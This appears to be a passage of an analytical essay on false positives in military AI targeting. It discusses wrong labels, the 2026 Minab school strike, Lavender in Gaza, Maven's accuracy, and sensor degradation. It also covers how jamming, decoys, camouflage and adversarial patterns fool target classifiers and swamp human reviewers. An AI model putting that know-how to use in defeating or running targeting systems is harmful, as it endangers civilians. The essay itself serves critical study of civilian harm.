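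Analysts who know the error rates exactly still can't tell which labels are wrong. Suppose a training set has the first section's 20 military and 80 civilian vehicles, and *r*0 is 0.2. Analysts then label 16 civilian vehicles military, so 44% of the 36 vehicles with that label are civilian. Correction can produce a classifier that does well on average, but it doesn't identify the 16 wrong labels. Nagaraj and colleagues call the result for the people concerned a "lottery of mistakes". They prove that the expected number of unforeseen mistakes on the training data depends on the probability that each label is wrong, and that the standard corrections leave it above zero. The only remedies are to relabel the data or make fewer predictions.

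Their method helps decide which predictions to withhold. It flips labels back at random, at rates consistent with the assumed noise, to create many plausible versions of the clean data. It then trains a model on each version and counts how often the models' answers conflict with the plausible labels for a given case. Cases with a high count are candidates for abstention or human review. The team tried this on clinical data, where a withheld prediction usually means another test. The method takes the noise rates as an input and assumes they are correct, so it doesn't help anyone who doesn't know them.

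### Wrong labels in the test set

A test compares the classifier's answers with labels, which may also be wrong. Diochnos uses "risk" only for error measured against the truth, and "disagreement rate" for error measured against labels that may be faulty. Test reports for target classifiers would be clearer if they made the same distinction.

In the first section's example, the classifier flagged 18 of 20 military vehicles and 4 of 80 civilian ones, all four of them lorries. Suppose the labels in the training and test sets came from the same database, which lists those four lorries as military. The table shows what the testers would measure. The last column adds a better classifier, which finds the same 18 military vehicles and correctly rejects the lorries.

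| | Original classifier, correct labels | Original classifier, four wrong labels | Better classifier, four wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 18 of 20 (90%) | 22 of 24 (92%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| False positive rate | 4 of 80 (5%) | 0 of 76 (0%) | 0 of 76 (0%) |
| Precision | 18 of 22 (82%) | 22 of 22 (100%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The original classifier repeats the mistake in the database, so the test counts each of its false positives as a correct detection. The better classifier therefore appears to have missed four more targets than the original, and a buyer comparing the two would choose the original.

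Test labels that are wrong independently of the classifier usually make it look worse than it is. The disappointing result gives engineers a reason to investigate, which may lead them to the bad labels. Errors that the labels and the classifier share make it look better than it is, and a high score is less likely to be investigated. Rechecking only the cases where the classifier and the label disagree won't find these shared errors. An audit has to include a random sample of objects both labelled and classified as military, and the auditors need evidence from outside the database.

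### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Munitions experts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States is known to have among the countries fighting. The school had begun sending pupils home because of the war, but most parents had half an hour or less to reach it. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in air strikes, has collected these accounts and traced the victims by name.

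The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images reviewed by the American broadcaster NPR show that the school got its own walls between 2013 and 2016. A later Bloomberg investigation found that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing the same investigation, reports that by 2018 commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school also had a website with photographs of its pupils and was listed in a local business directory.

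In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times but never changed the database's record, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. The core of the system, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

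The New York Times reported that the targeters used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because images that old would be from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared. Without the investigation file, we can't tell whether the images were older or coarser than reported, or whether the people looking at them saw what they expected from the record.

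Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target. Confidence in the military label stayed high throughout, according to officials cited in a Bloomberg account relayed by The New Indian Express. The reviewers had more than 1,000 targets to assess within days. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and the team did not look at Minab. An optional step would have checked the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. Because the reviewers all started from the same record, their agreement added little evidence, just as repeated looks add little when they share a source of noise. The law requires an attacker to verify a target, and having several people confirm the same old entry is a weak form of verification.

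Correct labels can become wrong as sites change use. If a hypothetical 1% of the military sites on a list pass into civilian use each year and nobody updates the list, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the labels are wrong after ten years, or 96 in a list of 1,000. This is why every label needs the date of its last independent check. These errors are also instance-dependent noise, because they occur only at sites that have changed.

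### The death toll and the unpublished investigation

Iranian state media gave a toll of 168. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) still used "more than 165" in June. Airwars counts between 157 and 168 dead, including at least 123 children. It has names for all 157 in its minimum, which excludes anyone named only on the official list.

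The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first said Iran had probably hit the school. In June he told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told a House committee in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike" and called the school "an active IRGC base". He said the full investigation, which began in March, was nearly finished.

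The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike had still not appeared by December 2026. In June senators tried to withhold the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon handed it over. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also put off an intelligence review of the strike. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, sources told Bloomberg in mid-October that senior officials meant to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officials said then that it had been nearly complete for months. The public therefore knows of its findings only through people who spoke anonymously.

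### How much software contributed

Three weeks after the strike, Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, probably from a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. According to these sources, analysts overlooked changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a closer analysis of the images or a simple internet search could have exposed it.

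Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. It reported that Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with the old intelligence and images. The software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which some personnel had expected to detect outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. After the strike, the company developed functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target.

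The two accounts agree that the error began with a record that people had failed to update. They differ over what happened next, and here Semafor's sources seem to claim too much. Software that compares new images with old ones might well have spotted the school, but software that ranks entries from a target database will repeat any errors in the database faster than people can check them. Palantir added the new functions afterwards, which suggests that Maven wasn't making such comparisons in February. This supports the company's description of its product, but also the complaint that users had trusted it too far.

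Bloomberg's account is later and better sourced, but it can't show that the school would have survived a slower process without Maven, since the old label had passed several reviews in earlier years. Earlier reports said that a language model inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but they don't establish whether the school was one of them. No one has publicly shown that a target classifier was run on an image of the building, either. Minab is strong evidence about database labels, but it provides almost none about the false positive rate of image classifiers.

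### Lavender

In Gaza, the dispute was over labels given to people. Yuval Abraham's investigation *'Lavender'* (2024), for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, early in the war that began in October 2023, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

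Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. One officer who had worked with the team that trained it said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry and civil defence workers, whom he didn't consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians by mistake. The formula for noisy labels supports his view. A rescue worker may phone officials and colleagues at odd hours and travel to places that have just been bombed. If people like him are labelled "militant" in the training data, others with the same habits will score high too.

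Some errors came from old records, as at Minab. The officers said Lavender could flag a person who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone whose previous owner had been correctly labelled as a militant.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the lists. From then on, a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. This check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but it tests nothing else about the label. Reviewers also tend to trust a machine's answer.

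The reported 10% error is the share of flagged people whom the checkers judged not to be affiliated, so it corresponds to a precision of 90%, not a false positive rate of 10%. If the error held for all 37,000 people flagged, Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700, about 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

Even the 10% only measures how often the checkers disagreed with the system. Abraham doesn't say how they defined an operative. If their definition was as loose as the one used in training, they would have counted any civil defence worker in the sample as a correct result, and the true share of civilians among those marked would have been higher. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership of its armed wing, so confirming that a person was affiliated didn't establish that they were a lawful target. The sample reflects the system as it stood when the staff checked it, and one officer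 said the definition of an operative was at times broader and included police and civil defence staff. The figure also excludes bystanders killed in strikes on correctly labelled militants.

The Israeli military rejected the description. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The military gave no error rate, and neither side has published the sample, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure. If the military's description is accurate, the protection of civilians depended on those examinations, and analysts could catch a wrong label only by using information other than the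 records that had produced it.

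## Measuring the effect of weather, sensor faults and jamming

Even a classifier trained on perfect labels has to work with whatever its sensor records. In October 2020, an executive at a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes the demonstration in its coverage of *Known Unknowns*, a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research report on data problems. The institute expects battlefield data always to vary more than the limited sample used to build and test a system.

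The effect of that variation depends on how it changes the measurements. A single storm can add noise, blank out part of an image and lower every temperature reading, and each of these changes affects false positives differently.

### Noise, gaps and shifts

Random noise scatters readings around the correct value. Data can also be missing, either from part of a picture or from a whole sensor. Systematic distortion moves many readings in the same direction, so averaging repeated readings doesn't remove it.

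The table changes the readings in the one-feature example and keeps the threshold at 3.09.

| Change in the readings | Civilian mean | Military mean | Standard deviation | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.1% | 81.9% |
| Random noise | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6.1% | 67.5% |
| All readings rise by 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 13.8% | 99.8% |
| Only civilian readings rise by 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 13.8% | 81.9% |
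| Only military readings fall by 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 13.8% |

When the civilian mean shifts from 0 to 2, the classifier flags 138 of every 1,000 civilian objects instead of one. If all readings rise together, perhaps because a thermal camera's calibration has drifted, the detection rate also rises, to 99.8%, so the system seems to have improved.

An engineer who knows about the drift can restore both original rates by raising the threshold to 5.09. That doesn't work when only the civilian readings have risen, because the classes are then closer together. A threshold of 5.09 would bring false positives back to 0.1%, but the system would find only 13.8% of the real targets.

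The effect of missing data depends on how the software handles the gap. Together, the four independent features in the section on separating the classes detected 81.9% of targets at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If a feature fails and the software identifies the failure, it can rely on the remaining features. Detection then falls to 65% with three features, 40% with two and 13.8% with one. The software misses many more targets, but it is no more likely to flag civilians.

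Software that doesn't detect the failure may substitute a placeholder for the fourth reading and add up the four as usual.

| Stand-in for the missing feature | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical civilian value | 0.02% | 46% |
| Value halfway between the classes | 0.14% | 68% |
| Typical military value | 0.8% | 85% |

A system that replaces a bad reading with its last good one will use a tank's reading for the current object whenever the previous object was a tank. The false positive rate is then eight times the rate in the test report.

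Some faults produce believable readings when the data should be missing. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) describes trials on a research vessel in which water splashed on a weather sensor, which then reported its maximum wind speed and humidity on a clear, calm day. In another trial, a disturbance in the heading sensor made the radar display swing about, because the radar relies on that sensor for its orientation. Built-in tests usually check for outright failure, so they tend to miss a sensor that is working badly.

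### Cameras and infrared

Fog scatters light, which lowers the contrast between a vehicle and the road and blurs the edges that a network uses to build its features. At night a camera collects little light, so random noise makes up more of the picture. Mud or a cracked lens hides part of the view.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained several driving-camera detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Performance fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night, an ordinary condition. The figure can't be applied to drones, because a car's camera is closer to what it films.

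Bad weather can cause both false detections and missed objects. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) reports that dense fog in drone images made parts of the background look like the objects the software was searching for, which led to false detections. In a scene with snow and fog, every method missed the buses because snow had changed their appearance too much. A single accuracy figure for "adverse weather" would combine both kinds of error, although only false detections could lead to an attack on something harmless.

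An infrared camera works in the dark because it records heat, but a vehicle's heat is less stable than its shape. The heat depends on whether the engine has been running, the vehicle's materials and the weather some hours earlier. Rain also weakens the image, and in Wright's trials the loss was roughly proportional to how hard it rained.

Most published tests of such detectors report mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the testers plot precision against detection rate as the threshold changes and take the area under the curve, then average the areas over the classes. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the real object closely enough. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that mAP covers all thresholds, so it doesn't give the number of misses or false positives at the threshold a user has set. The figures below therefore show how far performance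 falls, but they are not false positive rates.

*YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) tested a network on four vehicles in infrared footage that the US Army had recorded in a desert by day and night: a T-72 tank, a wheeled armoured vehicle, a pickup truck and an SUV. After training on footage from 1 to 2.5 kilometres, the network scored 99.6% at those distances and 37.7% at 3 kilometres. Vehicles look only slightly smaller at 3 kilometres than at 2.5. The lorry in the first section, for example, would be 30 pixels long instead of 36.

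At 3 kilometres the network found 62% of the tanks, and 30% of its "T-72" labels were wrong. A wrong label might be on a civilian SUV, on bare ground, or on a badly placed box, and precision counts all three equally. Safdar and colleagues list the lack of a false alarm analysis as a limitation of their study.

Longer distances didn't always produce poor results. When the network had trained on footage from 5 kilometres, it scored 99.5% at that distance at night and 88.3% by day. The sharp drop at 3 kilometres therefore probably came mostly from unfamiliarity with that distance, which more training data could fix, and much less from any rise in the irreducible error. The good scores may be somewhat inflated, though, because the footage consists of one-minute videos of vehicles driving in circles, and frames from the same video can be almost identical.

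*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO, 2026) reports tests of an infrared detector trained on three sets of drone images. The detector scored 63.3 mAP on new images from the same sets, 50.8 on a fourth set with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth set filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. The scoring required tighter boxes than Safdar's, so the two studies' numbers aren't comparable. The detector only had to find vehicles of any kind, which is easier than telling military vehicles from civilian ones.

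The team then added ordinary photographs from the new locations, converted to greyscale, to the training data. These contain no heat information, but adding them raised the two low scores by 8.5 and 8.1 points. Adding real infrared images from the same places raised the scores by 16.7 and 26.7 points. Unfamiliar viewpoints and surroundings therefore caused perhaps half of the loss in the first case and a third in the second. A buyer who asks only whether a system has passed a "thermal" test could overlook this.

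### Radar and sonar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path. It works through cloud and darkness, but its pictures have problems that photographs don't. Echoes from many small surfaces interfere and leave a grainy pattern called speckle. The top of a tall object can also appear closer to the radar than its base, an effect called layover, and may overlap a neighbouring object in the picture. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists speckle and layover among the conditions a recognizer must withstand, along with objects that block the view and electronic jamming.

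Tests of noise in radar images rarely reproduce all this. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) notes that researchers typically simulate noise by adding Gaussian noise, the bell-curve kind in the one-feature example. Such noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so a network can average much of it away across the picture, but it can't average away a wall that hides half a lorry. A good result with Gaussian noise is therefore weak evidence that the network can handle layover or a faulty antenna.

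A change of scene can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than noise does. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. It identified the vehicle type correctly 96.8% of the time in the kinds of scenes it had trained on (sandstone and bare soil), but 22.8% of the time among factories, city streets and woods.

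To find out what the network relied on, Shaya trained it on images with the vehicles blanked out. It still identified 75.6% of the vehicles in the familiar scenes but only 6.9% in the new ones, so it had learned which ground went with which vehicle. When Shaya blanked out the background instead, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the surroundings had been causing some of the errors. But this recovers only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost in the new scenes. Most of the drop must have other causes, which a supplier can't fix by removing the background.

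The angle at which the radar points down also affects accuracy. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Networks trained at a single angle were mostly over 80% accurate at that angle. Training on several angles instead of one didn't help, because each angle then had fewer images. The angle is always known, unlike fog or a hidden fault, and Shaya proposes passing an image to an analyst whenever the gap is large, which is easy to do and doesn't require a better network.

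Shaya's last experiment raises more concern about false positives. Libraries of reference images usually have gaps. Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but its images of the other ten were all from an angle 45 degrees away. The network recognised 9% of images of the ten, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of them as one of the 30, where random guessing would have given 75%. It seems to have learned to treat anything pictured from that angle as one of the 30. Shaya calls these wrong answers "confident", but the figures are counts of answers, not confidence scores, and the network could not answer "unknown".

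All 40 types were civilian, so none of these errors is a false positive as defined here. But the same mechanism would produce false positives if a library held steep-angle images of every enemy vehicle and few images of local vans. Armies have good reason to collect images of tanks before those of civilian vans.

Sonar forms images from sound, which bends as it passes through layers of warmer or saltier water. In shallow water, echoes also return from the surface and the seabed. These effects can blur an object's outline, produce a false object or put a shadow in the wrong place. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by a former naval officer, includes a study of AI for sonar in coastal waters, in which the models failed because of poor-quality sensor data. Vasankari concludes that navies need better arrangements for collecting and handling data. The dissertation's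 overall argument is that data limits military AI more than algorithms do.

That conclusion is plausible, but "poor data" can describe two problems with different remedies. If a model trained on clear recordings fails because it receives unclear ones, training it on unclear recordings should help, as training at 5 kilometres helped the infrared network. If the echo never contained the object's outline, the only remedy is to send the vessel past again or use another sensor.

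### The Pentagon's figures for Maven

The best-known military figures are for Maven, the American targeting system described in the first section. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Military Times repeated these figures in March 2026, while the Pentagon was investigating the strike on the school in Minab.

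These figures describe an earlier version of Maven. By the time of the war on Iran, Maven contained a language model that ranked targets, and the Pentagon had just made Maven an official programme and told every service to adopt it. The language model wouldn't have improved the image recognition, but two years of new training data might have. The 60% figure therefore can't be used as Maven's accuracy in that war, whether to defend the system or to criticise it.

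Even in 2024, the figures couldn't be used to calculate the risk to civilians. On the first section's road, with 20 military and 80 civilian vehicles, 60% accuracy would mean 40 errors. At most 20 of those could be missed military vehicles, so the software would flag at least 20 civilian vehicles, a false positive rate of 25% or more. But this calculation assumes that the software only sorts vehicles into military and civilian, and Maven's test was probably different. A coin toss between two equally common classes is right half the time, so a score below 30% suggests that the test had many classes or counted objects the software never found. The analysts' 84% is also an overall figure, and they presumably do worse in a snowstorm too.

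An experimental US Air Force targeting program performed even worse in 2021. It was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although it reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, attributed it to training on the wrong data. His explanation fits the radar and infrared studies, in which accuracy fell most in conditions the network hadn't been trained on.

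### Jamming, deception and lost communications

An opponent can deliberately cause any of the changes described so far. Jamming either widens the spread of the measurements, as the noisy sensor did in the example, or removes a sensor altogether, as with the missing feature. Deception moves measurements towards or across the class boundary.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, measured the effect of jamming using radar profiles of 12 simulated aircraft types. Each profile is a single line of echo strengths along the aircraft's length. Without jamming, the features of each type formed fairly distinct groups, but with strong jamming the groups spread out and overlapped. The team designed a network that separates the aircraft's echo from the jamming before classifying it. Its accuracy averaged about 94% across the test conditions, compared with 86% for the best existing method.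 When the noise and the jamming were each ten times as strong as the aircraft's echo, its accuracy was about 76%.

This is a good result for such a weak signal, and it shows that jamming doesn't always make recognition hopeless. But the network had trained on the same four kinds of jamming used in the test, so the result doesn't show how well it would perform if an opponent used a different kind. The test also measured confusion among aircraft types, not the share of airliners that a jammed radar would label as bombers.

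Using several kinds of sensor protects against jamming only while the jamming leaves some of them unaffected. If jamming disables the radar when weather has already disabled the camera, the system is left with the single feature that detects 13.8% of targets. The operators may not know why the sensors failed. Kunertova (2026) warns in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that it can be difficult to tell foreign interference from an ordinary failure in complex AI systems. Wright trains software to recognise patterns of fog, damage and attack in a sensor's signal, and reports that it detects them reliably. This software could be used to make a classifier abstain when a signal is compromised, but it may miss a decoy, which can leave the signal normal.

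Jamming can also cut the link between a weapon and the person supervising it. Kunertova notes that communications blackouts already shape the fighting in Ukraine. Suppose a reviewer rejects nine of every ten false positives. With the clean sensor, the software misclassifies 0.1% of civilian objects as targets, and the reviewer misses a tenth of those, or 0.01% of civilian objects. If jamming doubles the spread of the measurements and cuts the link, and the weapon continues without the reviewer, the share rises to 6.1%, about 600 times as high. A test of the software alone would show a rise only from 0.1% to 6.1%, because it would not measure the effect of losing the reviewer.

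The weapon's designers decide whether it continues an attack after losing its link to the operator. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that a strike always takes place on the operator's command, to keep civilians from being hit. Every other Ukrainian drone company the outlet interviewed said the same. Under that rule, losing the link ends the attack, so opponents have a reason to jam it and developers have a reason to drop the rule. Matviyuk also said his company is working on autonomous functions and wants to rely less on the human operator.

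### When an opponent chooses the inputs

An error rate measured on a random sample is a weighted average:

average error = sum over all conditions of (share of that condition × error rate in that condition)

Suppose 99% of civilian vehicles appear in ordinary surroundings, where the classifier never flags them, and the other 1% appear in an unusual setting, where it flags 10% of them. The average false positive rate is 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%, the same as in the running example. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen civilian vehicles would include about ten from the unusual setting and would typically find one false positive, which would look like a chance error.

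The 0.1% rate holds only while the share of vehicles in each setting stays the same. If an opponent gets half of all vehicles to appear in the unusual setting, the rate rises to 5%, and if all of them do, it rises to 10%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The test was conducted honestly, but on a sample in which nobody was looking for the classifier's weak points.

The mix of conditions also changes with the weather, but a tester can look up how many foggy days a region has and reweight the results. Testers have no such record for an opponent, who reacts to what works. A larger random sample would make the 0.1% error rate more precise but not more relevant. The error rate in each condition, and the highest of those rates, would be more useful, though testers can only list the conditions they think of.

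Fixing a weakness helps until the opponent finds another. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, compares this to the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's devices. The report estimates that engineers take days or weeks to develop a fix and can then send out a software update within hours. How long it takes to notice the attack depends on luck and on how often somebody checks. Until the update arrives, users are relying on an error rate that no longer applies.

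### Doubts about adversarial attacks

In the RAND report, an adversarial attack is an input that someone has altered, after analysing a neural network, so that the network misclassifies it. In one case, researchers printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle, although it still looked like a turtle to a person. In a target classifier, labelling a harmless object as a weapon would be a serious false positive.

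Zhang and colleagues think that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a danger to the US military than academic papers imply, but their own first experiment seems to be evidence against this. They attacked a network that sorted small everyday photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy, varying how much the attacker knew about it. Guessing would score 10%. An attacker who knew everything about the network reduced its accuracy to 8%, and one who had neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%.

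The doubts are about whether these attacks work outside the computer. Anyone able to alter image files inside an enemy's network could do far more damaging things. Other attackers have to change the physical object, and the effect may not survive changes in distance, viewing angle and weather. They also need to know how a secret system works. A pattern meant for a camera may do nothing to a radar image, so combining sensors gives some protection. The RAND team concludes that cheaper and simpler ways of hiding usually work better.

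Evidence from Ukraine supports that last point. Matviyuk said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged, though he considers it effective in large offensives, where vehicles aren't hidden. This is one developer's estimate, not a test result, and he sells drones that leave the final decision to an operator. Still, it suggests that ordinary camouflage, which requires no mathematical expertise, can defeat a classifier about half the time.

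RAND's reassuring findings don't extend to false positives, because the study covered only attempts to hide and left decoys for future work. An inflatable tank isn't a civilian object, so flagging one by mistake needn't hurt anyone who isn't standing nearby. The indirect effect may be larger, since the RAND report describes decoys as a way to overwhelm the people who check the software's output. If a reviewer has an hour to check 20 flagged objects, each gets three minutes. If 180 decoys are flagged as well, each object gets 18 seconds, which leaves the reviewer less time to notice that a flagged lorry belongs to a haulage firm.

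Camouflage can also endanger civilians, even though its direct effect is missed targets rather than false alarms. In the last row of the first table, the opponent has made military vehicles look more civilian, which lowers their mean score from 4 to 2. The false positive rate stays at 0.1%, but the system now detects only 13.8% of its targets. Its users will want to restore the earlier detection rate of 81.9%, which would require lowering the threshold from 3.09 to 1.09. At that threshold, the classifier flags 13.8% of all civilian objects, the same share as if the opponent had made civilian objects look more military.

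## Working out how many flagged targets are wrong

In an area with 99,000 civilian vehicles, even a false positive rate of 0.1% puts 99 of them on the list of targets. The share of the list that is wrong also depends on how many real targets are on it.

The precision therefore depends on three numbers, the detection rate *d*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*. Out of everything the system examines, a share *b* × *d* consists of real targets that it flags, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* consists of civilian objects that it flags. So

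precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

### One hundred thousand objects

Suppose the system examines 100,000 objects and 1,000 of them are real targets, a base rate of 1%. The detection and false positive rates come from the clean and noisy sensors in the one-feature example.

| | Real targets flagged (of 1,000) | Civilian objects flagged (of 99,000) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
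| Clean sensor | 819 | 99 | 89% | 99.7% |
| Noisy sensor, same threshold | 675 | about 6,060 | 10% | 93.6% |
| Noisy sensor, threshold raised | 138 | 99 | 58% | 99.0% |

With the clean sensor, about one in nine flagged objects is civilian. If the noise doubles and the threshold stays the same, that share rises to nine in ten.

Raising the threshold brings the false positive rate back to 0.1% and the number of civilian objects on the list back to 99. But the list now contains only 138 real targets, so 42% of it is civilian. A supplier that guaranteed a false positive rate of 0.1% in any weather would have met the guarantee even though the civilian share of the list roughly quadrupled.

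The same formula is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an object is a real target by *d* / *f*, which is 819 for the clean sensor and about 11 for the noisy one. The odds before a flag are 1 to 99, so a flag from the noisy sensor raises them to about 11 to 99, or one real target for every nine civilian objects.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all objects that are labelled correctly. The noisy sensor with its old threshold is 93.6% accurate, even though nine-tenths of the objects it flags are civilian. Software that labelled every object "civilian" would be 99% accurate, because 99,000 of the 100,000 objects are civilian.

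Two classifiers with the same accuracy can also make opposite errors. One that misses 500 of 1,000 targets and flags no civilian objects is 99.5% accurate. Another that finds all 1,000 targets but also flags 500 civilian objects has the same accuracy, though a third of the objects it flags are civilian. Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of objects in the test. With equal numbers of military and civilian objects, the clean sensor would score 90.9% instead of the 99.7% in the table.

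A somewhat more useful figure for early versions of Maven comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of the book, reports that more than half of the software's early detections were incorrect, which means its precision was below 50%. But the software was meant to detect people and vehicles of any kind, so a detection of a farmer could count as correct.

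The Intercept reported another figure from the book. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which relays it, the first models had a "detection accuracy" below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. This could mean the share of objects that the software found, in which case it missed most of them, or the share of its detections that were right, in which case most of what it marked was wrong. We can't use the figure in the formula without knowing which meaning was intended.

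### How the base rate changes the answer

The next table keeps each sensor's error rates fixed and changes only the number of real targets in the area.

| Base rate | Precision, clean sensor | Precision, noisy sensor, same threshold | Precision, noisy sensor, threshold raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.5% | 73% | 97% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 55% | 94% |
| 1% | 89% | 10% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 1.1% | 12% |
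| 0.01% | 8% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The drone in the first section had a precision of 82% on a road where a fifth of the vehicles were military. Over a town where one vehicle in 100 is military, the same drone with the same error rates would have a precision of 15%.

Commanders have to estimate the base rate from intelligence. Fredrick Stanford's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, summarised in C-UAS Hub's *Real-Time Threat Assessment with Imperfect Sensor Data*, builds such estimates into the alarm. One version of his model assumes the operator knows how likely a threat is at each location, and the alarm sounds when the probability of an attack passes that location's threshold. Another allows for attackers who choose their locations to avoid detection.

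The estimate can be badly wrong. A commander who believes that one vehicle in ten is military will expect 55% of the noisy sensor's flags to be right. If only one in 100 is military, just 10% of the flags will be right.

A successful campaign lowers the base rate, so officers who learned to trust the system early on should trust it less later. Suppose strikes destroy 900 of the 1,000 real targets, and the remaining 100 are no harder to recognise than the others were. The clean sensor will then flag about 82 real targets and 99 civilian objects, as before, so its precision falls from 89% to 45%.

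Screening the objects first leaves the classifier fewer to check, but it may not reduce the share of flagged targets that are wrong. Suppose a cheaper sensor discards everything that looks clearly civilian and passes on all 1,000 real targets and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The base rate is now 50%, and the formula with *f* = 0.1% gives a precision of 99.9%. But the civilian vehicles that pass the screen are the ones that look military, and they may well include the 99 that the classifier was going to flag anyway. In that case the false positive rate among the civilian vehicles that pass is 9.9% instead of 0.1%, and the precision is still 89%.

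### The false positive rate needed for a given precision

Somebody who starts from a required precision *p* can solve the formula for the false positive rate:

*f* = *d* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

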